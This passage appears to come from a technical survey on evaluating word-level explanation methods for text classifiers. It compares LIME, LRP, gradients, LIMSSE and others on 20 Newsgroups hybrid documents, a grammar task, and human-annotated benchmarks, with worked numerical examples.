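LIME gives the same numbers under certain conditions. The classifier's score for an altered copy of the post is b plus wᵢxᵢ for every word still present. LIME's own additive model can reproduce this without any error, and its weights must then be wᵢxᵢ, however LIME weights the copies by closeness. This requires that:

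- LIME explains the score and not the probability.
- Deleting one word does not change the values of the others.
- LIME sees enough different copies to separate the words' effects.
- Its model may use every word, and the fitting does not shrink the weights.

If LIME could use only two of the three words, it would assign them part of the third word's effect, because copies that keep many words tend to contain all three.

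Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, prove a more general result for five methods, including LRP, gradient times input and omission of one input. They ask whether the scores of a group of inputs add up to the change in output when the whole group is removed. The five methods meet this condition for groups of every size only if the model is linear or behaves as if it were, and in that case the methods are equivalent.

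### Small changes that end the agreement

Unlike the other methods in the table, squared gradients rank "moon" above "orbit", because they ignore how much of each word the post contains. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with two investments that return $1.05 and $10 per dollar. If somebody puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 to the final capital and the second $10,000. The gradient is larger for the second investment because an extra dollar would earn more there, even though the first contributed most of the final capital. Gradient norms, which condense the gradients of a word's 300 numbers into one positive number, have the same limitation.

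Length normalisation is easier to overlook. Many classifiers, including the SVM of Arras and colleagues, divide a post's tf-idf values by the length of its vector so that long and short posts are comparable. Deleting one word then raises the values of all the others. Suppose a post has raw values of 3 for "orbit" and 4 for "moon". The vector's length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the normalised values are 0.6 and 0.8. If the classifier gives "orbit" a weight of 2 and "moon" a weight of 1, with no constant, the score is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.

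| Word | Weight × normalised value | Omission | Shapley value | Gradient × raw value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "orbit" | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.48 |
| "moon" | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.48 |

Without "moon", the value of "orbit" rises to 1 and the score is still 2, so omission gives "moon" an importance of zero. In the last column, "moon" counts against the group, because slightly more of it would lower the value of "orbit". All four columns describe the same classifier correctly. Researchers who report that two methods disagree about a tf-idf model should first check whether both methods treated normalisation the same way.

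Measuring the change in probability causes a similar problem. In the three-word example, a two-class classifier would turn the score of 1.6 into a probability of 0.83. Without "orbit" the probability is 0.65, and without "moon" it is 0.73. The drops of about 0.19 and 0.10 rank the words in the same order as their contributions but don't preserve the ratio between them, and they shrink further as the probability approaches 1. With 20 groups, even the order can change, because a word can raise the probability of sci.space just by lowering the score of sci.med.

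### LIME and gradients on the religion pair

Ross and colleagues compared LIME with input gradients on their network for the religion pair. In the post they discuss, the gradients picked out all the words that LIME did, with similar weights. Both methods associated "church", "service" and the number 13 with Christianity, and "edu" with atheism. The methods also never disagreed on two longer posts, although LIME highlighted fewer words. Each explanation took about half a millisecond with gradients and 2.59 seconds with LIME, so gradients are more practical for explaining thousands of posts.

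Ross and colleagues take the match as support for gradient explanations, but it is weak evidence that either method is faithful in general. If the network treats words almost independently on these posts, the two methods have to give similar answers, so the match doesn't show how either would perform on a network in which words interact. Because the gradients were not multiplied by the tf-idf values, the match also requires the highlighted words to have fairly similar tf-idf values. The comparison is also visual and covers only a handful of posts.

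A network can easily be that close to additive on text. Ancona and colleagues trained a very shallow network to tell positive from negative film reviews, and all the methods they tested gave equivalent scores. The scores also predicted almost perfectly the effect of removing groups of words. The same is likely to happen with newsgroup posts, because a linear SVM classifies them as accurately as a convolutional network does, but equal accuracy does not prove it.

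A disagreement between the methods would have been more informative. With the invented "Posting" and "Host" classifier in the section on LIME, for example, omitting one word at a time misses both words, but LIME finds them. Such a difference shows that the words interact, which researchers can then investigate.

### What deletion does to a post

Poerner and colleagues object that deletion breaks the syntax of a text, so a classifier's output may change because of the damage rather than the missing word. This hardly matters for a bag-of-words model, but a filter that covers two words will receive pairs with one word blank. Arras and colleagues found that accuracy on correctly classified posts fell faster for CNN2 and CNN3 than for CNN1, whose filters cover single words. They suggest that the neighbours of a deleted word become harder to interpret. This is a sensible explanation, but the blanks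 themselves might also have distorted the filters' output.

The worry is reduced because the networks were trained on posts that already had gaps wherever word2vec did not cover a word, and because random deletion leaves as many gaps as deletion by relevance. But random gaps are scattered over the post, while the most relevant words may be next to each other, so deleting them can blank out a whole phrase. Poerner and colleagues avoid the problem by joining intact sentences from different posts, as the next section describes.

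Redundant keywords are a more serious problem on this dataset. Suppose a classifier adds 1 to the score for sci.space if a post contains "orbit" or "moon" or both, and 0.3 if it contains "launch". A post with all three words scores 1.3. Omission gives "launch" 0.3 and the other two words 0, so "launch" is deleted first. The Shapley values are 0.5 for "orbit", 0.5 for "moon" and 0.3 for "launch", so "launch" is deleted last.

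| Words deleted | Score, order from omission | Score, order from Shapley values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

Omission looks like the better method after one deletion, but the Shapley value looks better after two. Ancona and colleagues observed the same kind of reversal with a picture of a handwritten zero. Deleting the pixels that mattered most individually changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, deleting those ranked highest by integrated gradients had changed it more. Integrated gradients averages the gradient while the whole input grows from zero to its actual values, so it better captures the combined effects of inputs. Similarly, which method does better on a post with a dozen words about space may depend on whether the researchers stop after deleting five words or fifty.

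### A different ranking for sentiment

Rankings can also change with the task. Poerner and colleagues describe an earlier deletion test by Ancona and colleagues, in which the classifier labelled texts as positive or negative. Omitting one word and gradient times input were among the methods that tied for first place. LRP did worse, as did DeepLIFT, a related method that explains how the score differs from that of a baseline input.

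The classifier was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a text word by word and keeps a running memory. Its gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much new information enters the memory and how much old information is kept. If a new signal is 4 and the gate is 0.5, the memory receives 4 × 0.5 = 2.

LRP's basic rule covers sums, so it doesn't specify how to divide the relevance of a product between the signal and the gate. If the backward pass follows both factors as gradients do, each gets the full relevance of 2, and the total becomes 4. Poerner and colleagues instead treat the gate as a fixed weight, so the signal gets all the relevance. They adopted this rule because results from Ancona and colleagues suggested that LRP works badly on LSTMs when the gates also receive relevance. They also cite another test in which LRP with this rule did better than gradient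 norms on LSTMs.

The poor result may therefore be due more to one version of LRP than to the sentiment task. The two rankings also conflict less than they seem to, because Arras and colleagues did not test gradient times input separately, and on their networks it would have scored almost the same as LRP. Gradient norms did badly in both tests. Testing whether the task itself changes the ranking would require training the same kind of network on newsgroup posts and on reviews, with the same gate rule and the same number of deleted words.

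## Hybrid documents: the same methods on newsgroups, reviews and grammar

Poerner and colleagues left sentences whole, which avoids the damage that deletion does to a post. They mixed sentences from different posts, had a network classify the mixture, and checked whether an explanation method pointed to a sentence from the predicted newsgroup. They also tested the methods on customer reviews and on a grammar task in which the network has to connect distant words. The best method on newsgroups did badly on the grammar task.

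### Building and scoring a hybrid document

The researchers split the test posts into sentences, shuffle them all and join them in tens. Each word keeps the label of the post it came from. Here is an invented hybrid document with four sentences instead of ten:

| Sentence | Newsgroup of the original post |
| --- | --- |
| The goalie was hurt in the second period. | rec.sport.hockey |
| A small probe could reach orbit by June. | sci.space |
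| The doctor told me to rest. | sci.med |
| Thanks in advance. | comp.graphics |

Suppose a network assigns this text to sci.space. The explanation method then gives every word a relevance score for sci.space, and only the word with the highest score counts. If that word is "orbit", the method scores a hit, and if it is "doctor", a miss. "June" would also be a hit, because any word from the sci.space sentence will do. As a formula:

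hit(φ, X) = 1 if y(X, rmax(X, φ)) = f(X), and 0 otherwise

- X is the hybrid document and φ the explanation method.
- f(X) is the class that the network predicts.
- rmax(X, φ) is the position of the word with the highest relevance score for that class.
- y(X, t) is the label of the post that the word at position t came from.

The share of hybrid documents with a hit is the method's pointing game accuracy, a measure borrowed from computer vision.

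If the network had assigned the example to sci.electronics, no word could have scored a hit. Poerner and colleagues discarded such documents, which made up 14% to 20% of the newsgroup hybrids, depending on the network, but less than 0.1% of the review hybrids. Ten sentences drawn evenly from 20 groups would cover only about eight of them, so a network can easily choose a missing group, while ten review sentences nearly always come from both positive and negative reviews. Many newsgroup sentences also contain little about their topic, such as "Fair enough", which begins one real hybrid.

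Between 3,022 and 3,230 newsgroup hybrids remained for each network. All methods explained the same documents for a given network, but the documents could differ between networks.

### Five networks

Poerner and colleagues used the stripped version of 20 Newsgroups and trained one network of each of five types:

- **LSTM:** the network with a running memory from the previous section, here reading in both directions.
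- **GRU (gated recurrent unit):** works like an LSTM but has fewer gates and a simpler memory.
- **QLSTM and QGRU:** "quasi-recurrent" versions of the first two. Filters covering five neighbouring words calculate the new information and the gates, so the only thing the network carries along the text is the gated memory.
- **CNN:** a convolutional network like those in the *FIND* experiment, but with filters covering five words.

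The networks assigned 70.5% to 73.5% of ordinary test posts to the right newsgroup, according to the supplement to Poerner and colleagues' paper. They classified at least 95% of reviews correctly, where they only had to tell positive from negative.

### LIMSSE, a version of LIME for word sequences

LIME deletes random words from all over a post, which does little harm if the classifier ignores word order. These five networks don't ignore it, so Poerner and colleagues developed LIMSSE (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Substring-based Explanations). It works in four steps:

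1. Choose a length between one and six words at random, then a random starting point.
2. Cut out that run of words and have the network classify it on its own.
3. Do this 3,000 times.
4. Fit an additive model that predicts the network's output from the words in each run. The weights of the words are the relevance scores.

From "the probe left the orbit", LIMSSE might take "probe left the" but never "probe the orbit". In the version that explains the network's raw score, it looks for the weights v that make this sum as small as possible:

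Σₙ (zₙ · v − s(k, Zₙ))²

Here Zₙ is the nth run of words and s(k, Zₙ) is the network's score for class k on that run. The list zₙ has a 1 for each position inside the run and a 0 everywhere else, so zₙ · v is the sum of the weights of the words in the run.

Poerner and colleagues call this version magnitude-sensitive because it uses the size of the score. A second magnitude-sensitive version uses the probability instead. A third, "black-box" version uses only the class the network chose on each run, so a narrow decision counts the same as a clear one. It did worse than the others in almost every comparison, reaching 0.78 to 0.84 on newsgroups.

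LIMSSE also differs from LIME in how far its samples are from the original post. LIME gives more weight to samples that keep most of the words. A LIMSSE sample keeps at most six words, which might be 3% of a hybrid document, and LIMSSE does not weight samples by their closeness to the original. It therefore describes how the network treats short phrases on their own, which should be a good guide to how it treats the whole text when labels depend on keywords.

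The experiment does not show whether LIMSSE is better than LIME, because Poerner and colleagues did not include the original LIME in their comparison.

### Results on newsgroups and reviews

The table gives the lowest and highest pointing game accuracy across the networks. It covers the magnitude-sensitive version of LIMSSE and the gradient norm, and both methods explain raw scores.

| Top word chosen by | Newsgroups | Reviews | Subject of a verb |
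| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIMSSE | 0.83–0.89 | 0.91–0.94 | 0.62–0.67 |
| LRP | 0.79–0.89 | 0.84–0.92 | 0.86–0.91 |
| Gradient norm | 0.25–0.79 | 0.61–0.70 | 0.19–0.63 |
| Random choice | 0.19–0.22 | 0.66–0.70 | 0.27 |
| Always the last word | – | – | 0.66–0.67 |

On newsgroups, LIMSSE beat LRP by three or four points on the GRU, QGRU and LSTM and by one point on the QLSTM. The two methods tied on the CNN. With about 3,100 documents, each accuracy has a standard error of roughly 0.6 points, so the larger gaps are unlikely to be due to the choice of documents. They could still depend on the particular networks, since there was only one of each type.

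The gradient norm did reasonably well on the CNN (0.79), but on the LSTM it scored 0.25, hardly better than picking a word at random. On reviews it performed at about chance level on most of the networks. Poerner and colleagues suspect that the cause is the missing sign, as it was for sensitivity analysis, since "terrible" can have as large a gradient as "great".

The CNN results also support the previous section's point that LRP and gradient times input are nearly the same method on networks with rectified linear units. Both scored 0.89 on newsgroups and 0.86 on reviews. These results alone give no reason to prefer either method, but on the LSTM, which has other kinds of units, gradient times input scored only 0.59 on newsgroups while LRP scored 0.79.

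Some of LRP's weaker results on reviews probably come from explaining only one class's score. A two-class network can register praise by lowering the negative score. Suppose "great" lowers that score from 1 to −1 and leaves the positive score at 1. The probability of "positive" rises from 0.50 to 0.88, but an explanation of the positive score gives "great" no relevance. On the review CNN, gradient times input scored 0.86 when it explained the raw score and 0.95 when it explained the probability. On the newsgroup CNN, explaining the raw score worked better (0.89 against 0.81), so neither output is generally the better one to explain.

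### Finding the subject of a sentence

For the grammar task, the network reads the part of a Wikipedia sentence before the verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. Poerner and colleagues trained a GRU, a QGRU, an LSTM and a QLSTM, and all four were right at least 98.5% of the time. When the prediction is correct, an explanation method scores a hit only if its top word is the verb's subject. There were about 1.4 million such test sentences, so chance differences between methods are negligible.

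LIMSSE found the subject in 62% to 67% of them. Always choosing the word directly before the verb, which requires no knowledge of the network, is right in 66% to 67%. LRP found the subject in 86% to 91%. Omitting one word at a time, which had scored below LIMSSE on every newsgroup network, found it in 79% to 81%.

The reason is that LIMSSE's samples are short. Consider the earlier example "the children in the green house said that the big telescope", where the next verb must be singular. If LIMSSE cuts out "in the green house", the network receives these four words as if the verb came next, and it will probably predict a singular verb because of "house". It will probably also predict a singular verb after "that the big telescope", because of "telescope", so both nouns look like good evidence. To show that "house" doesn't matter in the full sentence, LIMSSE would need samples that contain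 both "house" and "telescope". Only one possible sample is long enough, "house said that the big telescope", and samples that contain "house" without "telescope" are far more common. No sample is long enough to contain both "children" and "telescope".

In the other example, "the children in the green house who broke the big telescope", LIMSSE might well select "children", which would count as a hit. But it would select the word because it is the only plural noun, not because LIMSSE had detected that the network connects it with the verb.

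Poerner and colleagues show the problem in a real sentence, where 13 words separate the subject "information" from the verb "is". The sentence also contains the singular nouns "culture", "return" and "religion", and LIMSSE highlighted singular nouns regardless of their place in the sentence.

This accounts for only part of LIMSSE's misses. Poerner and colleagues also counted how often each method's top word was any noun with the predicted number. LIMSSE managed this in 74% to 82% of the correctly predicted sentences, so in 12% to 15% it chose a suitable noun that was not the subject. In another 18% to 26%, its top word wasn't a suitable noun. A likely reason is that many samples contain no noun or start mid-phrase. The networks had learned from the beginnings of sentences, so their output for a fragment like "of the" may mean very little.

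Longer samples might help LIMSSE with grammar, but the paper tests only lengths up to six. They would also make it harder to separate the effects of individual words, which LIMSSE does well on newsgroups.

### How much the reversal proves

Besides having a different task, the grammar networks are smaller than the newsgroup networks, read in one direction only, and start from random word vectors instead of pretrained ones. The definition of a hit also changes, from any word in the right sentence to one particular word, the subject. But a stricter test can't explain why LRP did at least as well on grammar as on newsgroups with the same types of network. The target wasn't especially small either, since a random word was the subject 27% of the time.

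A similar pattern appears within a single method, occlusion, which replaces words with blanks and measures how the score changes. On the newsgroup LSTM, occlusion's accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.74 when it blanked out seven neighbouring words at a time instead of one. A newsgroup hybrid can contain several words that support the same group, so removing one may barely change the score. On the grammar LSTM, the same change lowered accuracy from 0.86 to 0.63, because a seven-word gap often removes the subject and its neighbours together, so the score change doesn't show which word mattered. Accuracy dropped on all four grammar networks, while the gain on newsgroups was clear only for the LSTM.

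The reversal suggests only that a method leading on keyword-driven data may not lead on a task that depends on sentence structure. It does not show that LRP is always better. The grammar networks predicted the wrong grammatical number in about 20,000 sentences. In those sentences, LRP's top word was a noun with the predicted number in 52% to 63% of cases, compared with 52% to 55% for LIMSSE, and LIMSSE was slightly ahead on the LSTM.

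Poerner and colleagues recommend LRP and DeepLIFT, which gave similar results, for both small-context and large-context tasks, and LIMSSE for small-context tasks only. This advice is sensible if one knows which kind of task a network is solving. But a researcher who wants to explain a network trained on complaints or medical notes may not know whether it relies on keywords, and could not find out from a good score on newsgroups.

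### Does the evidence lie in the right sentence?

The hybrid test assumes that, on average, the strongest evidence for a class is in a sentence from that class. Poerner and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, such as a positive review that contains a complaint. Exceptions also occur in newsgroups because related groups share vocabulary. One hybrid, which the LSTM assigned to comp.windows.x, includes sentences about downloading image files by FTP. These sentences probably come from another computer group, but they could easily have contributed to the decision. In that case, a faithful method that pointed to "FTP" would be given a miss.

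The comp.windows.x sentence in that hybrid is mostly an address in Dortmund with telephone and fax numbers. Poerner and colleagues found these numbers in three comp.windows.x posts and nowhere else in the collection. The numbers are left over from a signature that the stripping rules missed, and a method that chose one of them would score a hit.

This is a strength of the design, because a test based on topic words would count the fax number as a mistake even if the network had relied on it. But a hit doesn't mean that the network has learned anything about the topic, so high pointing game accuracy doesn't show that a classifier is free of shortcuts. The researchers also compared the methods with words that people had marked as relevant, which the next section covers.

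Names can make scores misleading when they appear outside their usual group. "Henry", for example, occurs mostly in sci.space. If a hybrid combines a sci.med sentence that mentions Henry with an uninformative sci.space sentence, the network may choose sci.space because of the name. An explanation that points to "Henry" is then faithful but counts as a miss. It would count as a hit if the sentence with the name had come from sci.space.

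Discarding documents removes only some of these cases, because the predicted group may be present by coincidence. A rough estimate of how many remain assumes that all groups supply equally many sentences, and that a network misled by one sentence is equally likely to choose any wrong group. The chance that at least one of the other nine sentences comes from the chosen group is then 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 0.37, so for every 63 misled decisions discarded, 37 would stay in the test. If all the discarded hybrids (14% to 20%) were misled decisions, another 8% to 12% would have stayed in, making up 10% to 15% of the remaining documents.

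Under these assumptions, a perfectly faithful method would score only 0.85 to 0.90, about what LIMSSE achieved. The true limit could be quite different, since networks confuse related groups more often than unrelated ones and some groups have far longer posts than others. Still, LIMSSE's 0.83 on the LSTM does not imply an error rate of 17%.

The grammar task has a similar weakness. In "few if any events in history", "few" is a reasonable clue to a plural verb, but it isn't the subject. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) later applied the pointing game to an LSTM trained as a language model, and counted how often the subject had the largest relevance score, whether positive or negative. It did in 65% of simple sentences but only 16% of sentences with an object relative clause, such as "the goalie that the fans love". The paper uses this percentage to measure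 how interpretable the network is, whereas Poerner and colleagues use pointing game accuracy to judge explanation methods. A low score could mean that the network relied on other words, or that the method failed to show that it relied on the subject.

Poerner and colleagues concede that the absolute accuracies should be taken "with a grain of salt", but argue that comparisons between methods remain valid. This holds if the test's flaws affect all methods equally, but they may not. A method could ignore the network's workings and pick the word most typical of the predicted group, according to counts from the training posts. In the example with Henry, it might choose "launch" in the sci.space sentence and score a hit for finding what the network should have used, where the faithful method scored a miss.

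LIMSSE may have a smaller advantage of this kind. The sentences in a hybrid are unrelated, and most of LIMSSE's short samples fall within a single sentence, so the test suits a method that scores phrases in isolation. LIMSSE might do less well on a complete post, where one sentence can change the meaning of the next. Its lead over LRP on newsgroups is at most four points, which is small enough for such effects to matter. The gap between the gradient norm (0.25) and LRP (0.79) on the same documents with the LSTM is much too large for them to explain.

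## People as judges of newsgroup explanations

Besides using hybrid documents, Poerner and colleagues tested explanation methods on posts in which people had marked the important words. Other researchers have asked people to guess a classifier's output from highlighted words, or to rate how well words suit a newsgroup. In all three designs, people can easily judge whether an explanation is plausible, but not whether it is faithful to the classifier.

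### Marking the important words

The marked posts come from *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (Mohseni and Ragan, 2018). Two electrical engineers and two physicians annotated 100 posts from sci.electronics and 100 from sci.med. They knew each post's topic and were told to highlight the words without which a reader could not recognize that topic. Taken literally, this instruction excludes many good keywords. For example, a post with "voltage", "resistor" and "circuit" is still recognizable as electronics if any one of them is removed, but the annotators presumably marked all three.

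The annotators saw no machine-made explanations while they worked. Mohseni and Ragan chose this procedure because an explanation might influence the person judging it, and because researchers can compare the same marks with explanations from any method. Mohseni, Block and Ragan published the marks as weighted words in their *ML Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark*.

Poerner and colleagues used 188 of the posts and counted a hit when a method's top word was on the annotator's list. They left out the 20% to 27% of posts that the network had misclassified. The table compares the results with those on newsgroup hybrids, giving the lowest and highest accuracy across the five networks.

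| Top word chosen by | Human-marked posts | Hybrid documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIMSSE | 0.76–0.85 | 0.83–0.89 |
| LRP | 0.72–0.85 | 0.79–0.89 |
| Gradient times input | 0.14–0.80 | 0.59–0.89 |
| Gradient norm | 0.07–0.74 | 0.25–0.79 |
| Random choice | 0.06–0.09 | 0.19–0.22 |

The human marks are a stricter test because a method has to find a particular word, not just the right sentence. This is harder in networks whose filters cover several words, since a method can easily credit a neighbour of the word that counted. Cell decomposition, which tracks what each word adds to a network's memory, scored 0.79 on the hybrids with the QGRU but only 0.36 on the marked posts. Poerner and colleagues attribute the drop to such misplaced credit.

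High agreement with the annotators is evidence of faithfulness, because LIMSSE gets all its information about electronics by querying the network. If its top word is on the list in about 80% of posts, when a random word would be there in less than 10%, the network must respond to many of the same words as the annotators. Low agreement is harder to interpret. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, point out that the explanation method may be poor, but the model may also be inaccurate or reason differently from people. On the LSTM, the gradient norm's score of 0.07 is probably due to the method, since LIMSSE and LRP found marked words in about three quarters of the same posts.

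Mohseni and Ragan treat disagreement with people's markings as a flaw in the explanation. They tested their benchmark on photographs, where only 39% of the area that LIME highlighted matched what people had marked. In one picture of a cat, two of the highlighted patches were not on the cat. But an image classifier may use the background. In *MAIRE*, Sharma, Reddy and colleagues (2020) explained a network's decision about a photograph of a bluetick hound, and their method highlighted mostly background. When they removed the patch with snow, the network's confidence fell to 0.007. People asked to mark the dog would not have marked the snow, so the benchmark would have penalized a correct explanation.

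### The weight of "Kolstad"

The newsgroup counterpart of the snow is "Kolstad", the surname that LRP highlighted and the annotator left unmarked. Poerner and colleagues count 11 of its 13 occurrences in sci.electronics. If all 20 groups contain the same amount of text, the other 19 groups have an average of 2/19 occurrences each, and the likelihood ratio is

11 / (2/19) = 104.5

A word drawn at random from sci.electronics is therefore about 105 times as likely to be "Kolstad" as one drawn from the other groups. Before anyone reads the name, the odds of sci.electronics are 1 to 19. Afterwards they are 104.5 to 19, or 5.5 to 1, a probability of 85%.

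Few topic words are such strong evidence. Suppose "voltage" occurred 100 times in the collection, 70 of them in sci.electronics. Its ratio would be only 44. But classifiers often discount rare words, as EluciDebug's naive Bayes does by adding an imaginary occurrence of every word to every group. That reverses the order:

| Word | In sci.electronics | Elsewhere | Likelihood ratio | With one extra occurrence per group |
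| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Kolstad" | 11 | 2 | 104.5 | 10.9 |
| "voltage" (invented counts) | 70 | 30 | 44.3 | 27.5 |

The name is still a good clue after the discount, but no longer the better of the two. The 13 occurrences may also come from fewer than 13 posts, since the "From" line of the post in question contains the name twice. That post is in the test set, so the network was not trained on it, and the training posts were stripped, which removed any occurrences in headers. The network therefore had fewer occurrences of "Kolstad" to learn from than the counts for the whole collection suggest.

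The objection to using human marks as the right answer doesn't depend on the exact ratio. Poerner and colleagues left out misclassified posts, which probably also removed many of the cases in which the network relied on something odd. That would make the annotators and the explanation methods look more alike than they are.

### Guessing the classifier's output

Another way to involve people is to show them a text with highlighted words and ask what the classifier predicted. *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) did this for the religion pair and for film reviews labelled positive or negative. Nguyen trained a logistic regression model, which is additive, and a neural network with 512 hidden units. The network was right on 93.9% of the newsgroup posts and 83.2% of the reviews.

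Nguyen first compared the explanation methods by deleting words, starting with the highest relevance score for the predicted class. One measure is the switching point, the share of a text's words that has to go before the prediction changes. The other, AOPC (area over the perturbation curve), is the average drop in probability over the first K deletions:

AOPC = 1/(K + 1) × ⟨Σₖ (f(x) − f(x without its top k words))⟩

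Here f is the probability of the predicted class, the sum runs from k = 1 to K, and the angle brackets mean an average over all texts. If K = 2 and the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and then to 0.5, the result is (0.2 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.2. Nguyen set K to 10.

In the second part of the study, 406 crowd workers made 7,200 guesses about newsgroup posts and 445 made 8,100 guesses about reviews. All the guesses concerned the neural network. The workers saw the whole text with 10 or 20 words highlighted, and five of them judged each explanation. They knew the network could be wrong and that they had to guess its output, not the true label.

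| Words chosen by | Switching point, newsgroups | Switching point, reviews | Correct guesses, newsgroups | Correct guesses, reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 88.8% | 68.4% | 61.6% | 52.2% |
| LIME, 500 samples | 53.3% | 19.7% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 25.9% | 6.6% | 76.1% | 85.1% |
| Omission of one word | 26.6% | 6.4% | 74.4% | 86.8% |
| Gradient | 22.3% | 6.4% | 79.0% | 85.1% |

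Both tests easily distinguish random words from real explanations, but their results are less consistent when comparing real explanations with each other. On newsgroups, giving LIME ten times as many samples halved the switching point but raised the share of correct guesses by only two percentage points. With 1,440 guesses per method, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

Nguyen describes the correlation between the deletion scores and the workers' accuracy as moderate. The strongest reported correlation is 0.37, for negative predictions on positive reviews, and several are below 0.2. Only five workers saw each explanation, so chance probably weakens the correlations. Highlighted words that matter to the classifier seem to help people predict its output, but a deletion score is a poor guide to how much any one explanation will help.

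For one kind of newsgroup post, the correlation with AOPC had the wrong sign (−0.16). Workers guessed the network's output correctly less often when the highlighted words affected it more. Nguyen calls these posts true positives. The positive class makes up 44.49% of the data, the same share as alt.atheism, so they must be alt.atheism posts that the network classified correctly. The next table shows the share of correct guesses with ten highlighted words.

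| Post from | Network's prediction | Random words | Omission | Gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| alt.atheism | atheism | 66% | 65% | 71% |
| soc.religion.christian | Christianity | 66% | 80% | 83% |
| soc.religion.christian | atheism | 49% | 69% | 69% |
| alt.atheism | Christianity | 51% | 75% | 79% |

On correctly classified atheist posts, the words chosen by omission helped crowd workers no more than random words did. In these posts, "Posting", "Host" and "Keith" are good clues to the class. Nguyen does not mention removing headers, and the network was as accurate as the SVM that had learned from headers in the LIME study. The most faithful explanations may therefore have highlighted header words and names, which mean nothing to a crowd worker. Nguyen likewise suggests that the classifier "picks up on spurious features" that may have confused the workers.

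In one example, the network assigned an atheist's e-mail to soc.religion.christian. The highlighted words included "thank", "mail", "seminary", "question" and "proofs", all of which are more common in the Christian group, and deleting a few of them changed the prediction. But the e-mail clearly came from an atheist, so the workers guessed atheism. Nguyen thinks it would have helped to also show words that counted against the prediction, such as "atheists", or how often each highlighted word occurs in the two groups.

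### Guessing from ten words without the text

Sharma and colleagues did not show people any of the text. Their method, MAIRE, searches for a simple rule that covers as many inputs as possible, provided the classifier gives nearly all of them the same label. For texts, the result is a short list of words. They compared MAIRE with LIME; SHAP, which estimates Shapley values; Anchors, which searches for a few words that almost guarantee the prediction; and L2X, which trains a second model to select informative words.

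The study used ten film reviews and ten posts from the medicine, graphics, Christianity and atheism groups. For each text, 25 annotators saw at most ten words selected by each method and tried to infer the label. An answer counted as correct if it matched the classifier's output, and "can not infer" counted as wrong.

| Texts | LIME | SHAP | Anchors | L2X | MAIRE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
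| Film reviews | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

L2X led on reviews and MAIRE on newsgroups. The averages are less precise than the number of annotators (25) suggests, because there were only ten texts of each kind. If everyone changed their answer for one text, a method's score would move by ten points, twice MAIRE's lead over Anchors. The classifiers also differed (500 decision trees for the reviews, a neural network for the newsgroups), so the change in leader need not mean that the methods suit different kinds of text.

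The word lists suggest another reason for caution. One post asks whether the antibiotic erythromycin works against pneumonia, and the answer comes after a line that introduces a quotation. The lists from LIME and L2X include "edu", and SHAP's includes "writes", while MAIRE's ten words include "bacterial", "pathogens" and "pneumoniae". An annotator will find MAIRE's list easier. But if the network did use "edu", LIME and L2X were right to include it among their ten words, and the scoring favoured MAIRE for leaving it out. Sharma and colleagues used deletion to check their explanations of photographs, but for text they report only the annotators' accuracy.

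### Rating a classifier's word lists

People can also judge what a classifier has learned about a whole group. Guidotti and Ferrara (2021), in *An Explainable Probabilistic Classifier for Categorical Data Inspired to Quantum Physics*, asked 45 people whether words were relevant, neutral or not relevant to a newsgroup. The words were the top six from each of seven classifiers, merged into one list per group so that nobody could tell which classifier a word came from. The score of a word t for a group c is

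σ(t, c) = r(t, c) − n(t, c)

where r is the share of people who called the word relevant and n the share who called it not relevant. If 30 of the 45 chose "relevant" and nine "not relevant", the score is 0.67 − 0.20 = 0.47. A classifier's score is the average over all its words.

| Classifier | Score | Accuracy on 20 groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multinomial naive Bayes | 0.696 | 74.4% |
| The new classifier | 0.598 | 87.3% |
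| Random forest | 0.376 | 73.9% |
| SVM | 0.270 | 78.8% |
| Logistic regression | 0.256 | 80.5% |
| Decision tree | 0.146 | 54.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | −0.200 | 52.9% |

Guidotti and Ferrara set some of the ratings themselves. Before the 45 people rated the rest, they removed common function words, punctuation, unclear abbreviations and words that were "clearly unrelated" to the group, and gave each of these a score of −1. Even one such word can lower a classifier's average considerably. If five of its six words score 0.8 and the sixth was removed, the average is (5 × 0.8 − 1) / 6 = 0.5. The classifiers had learned from uncleaned text, so words like "nntp" and "sgi" were probably among those removed. It is reasonable to give the lowest possible score to a classifier that relies on such words, but it would be exactly wrong to give that score to the explanation that revealed them.

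The scores also depend on how the researchers obtained the words. For naive Bayes and the other five established classifiers, they added up LIME's relevance scores over all test posts, but for the new classifier they used its own weights. Naive Bayes came first with LIME's words, but its own most probable words for the baseball group are mostly punctuation marks and "the". A second list from the new classifier, based on the group as a whole, includes baseball teams ("Phillies", "Braves", "Mets") and a player ("Alomar"). Many people in the survey did not know such names, so they could have rejected words about baseball for the same reason they would reject "Kolstad".

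### How plausible explanations win

A topic word lets a person name the group whether or not the classifier used that word. Suppose a classifier relies on topic words in 80 of 100 posts and on a person's name in the other 20. People guess its output correctly 95% of the time when they see topic words and 50% of the time when they see only a name. With a perfectly faithful explanation method, they would guess correctly on 86 posts (76 of the 80 and 10 of the 20). With a method that always highlighted topic words, they would guess correctly on 95, even though the method would be wrong about the 20 posts where the classifier relied on a name.

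*When Stability meets Sufficiency* (2021), a paper on finding small sets of words that are enough to explain a prediction, includes a sci.med post that a network misclassified as soc.religion.christian.

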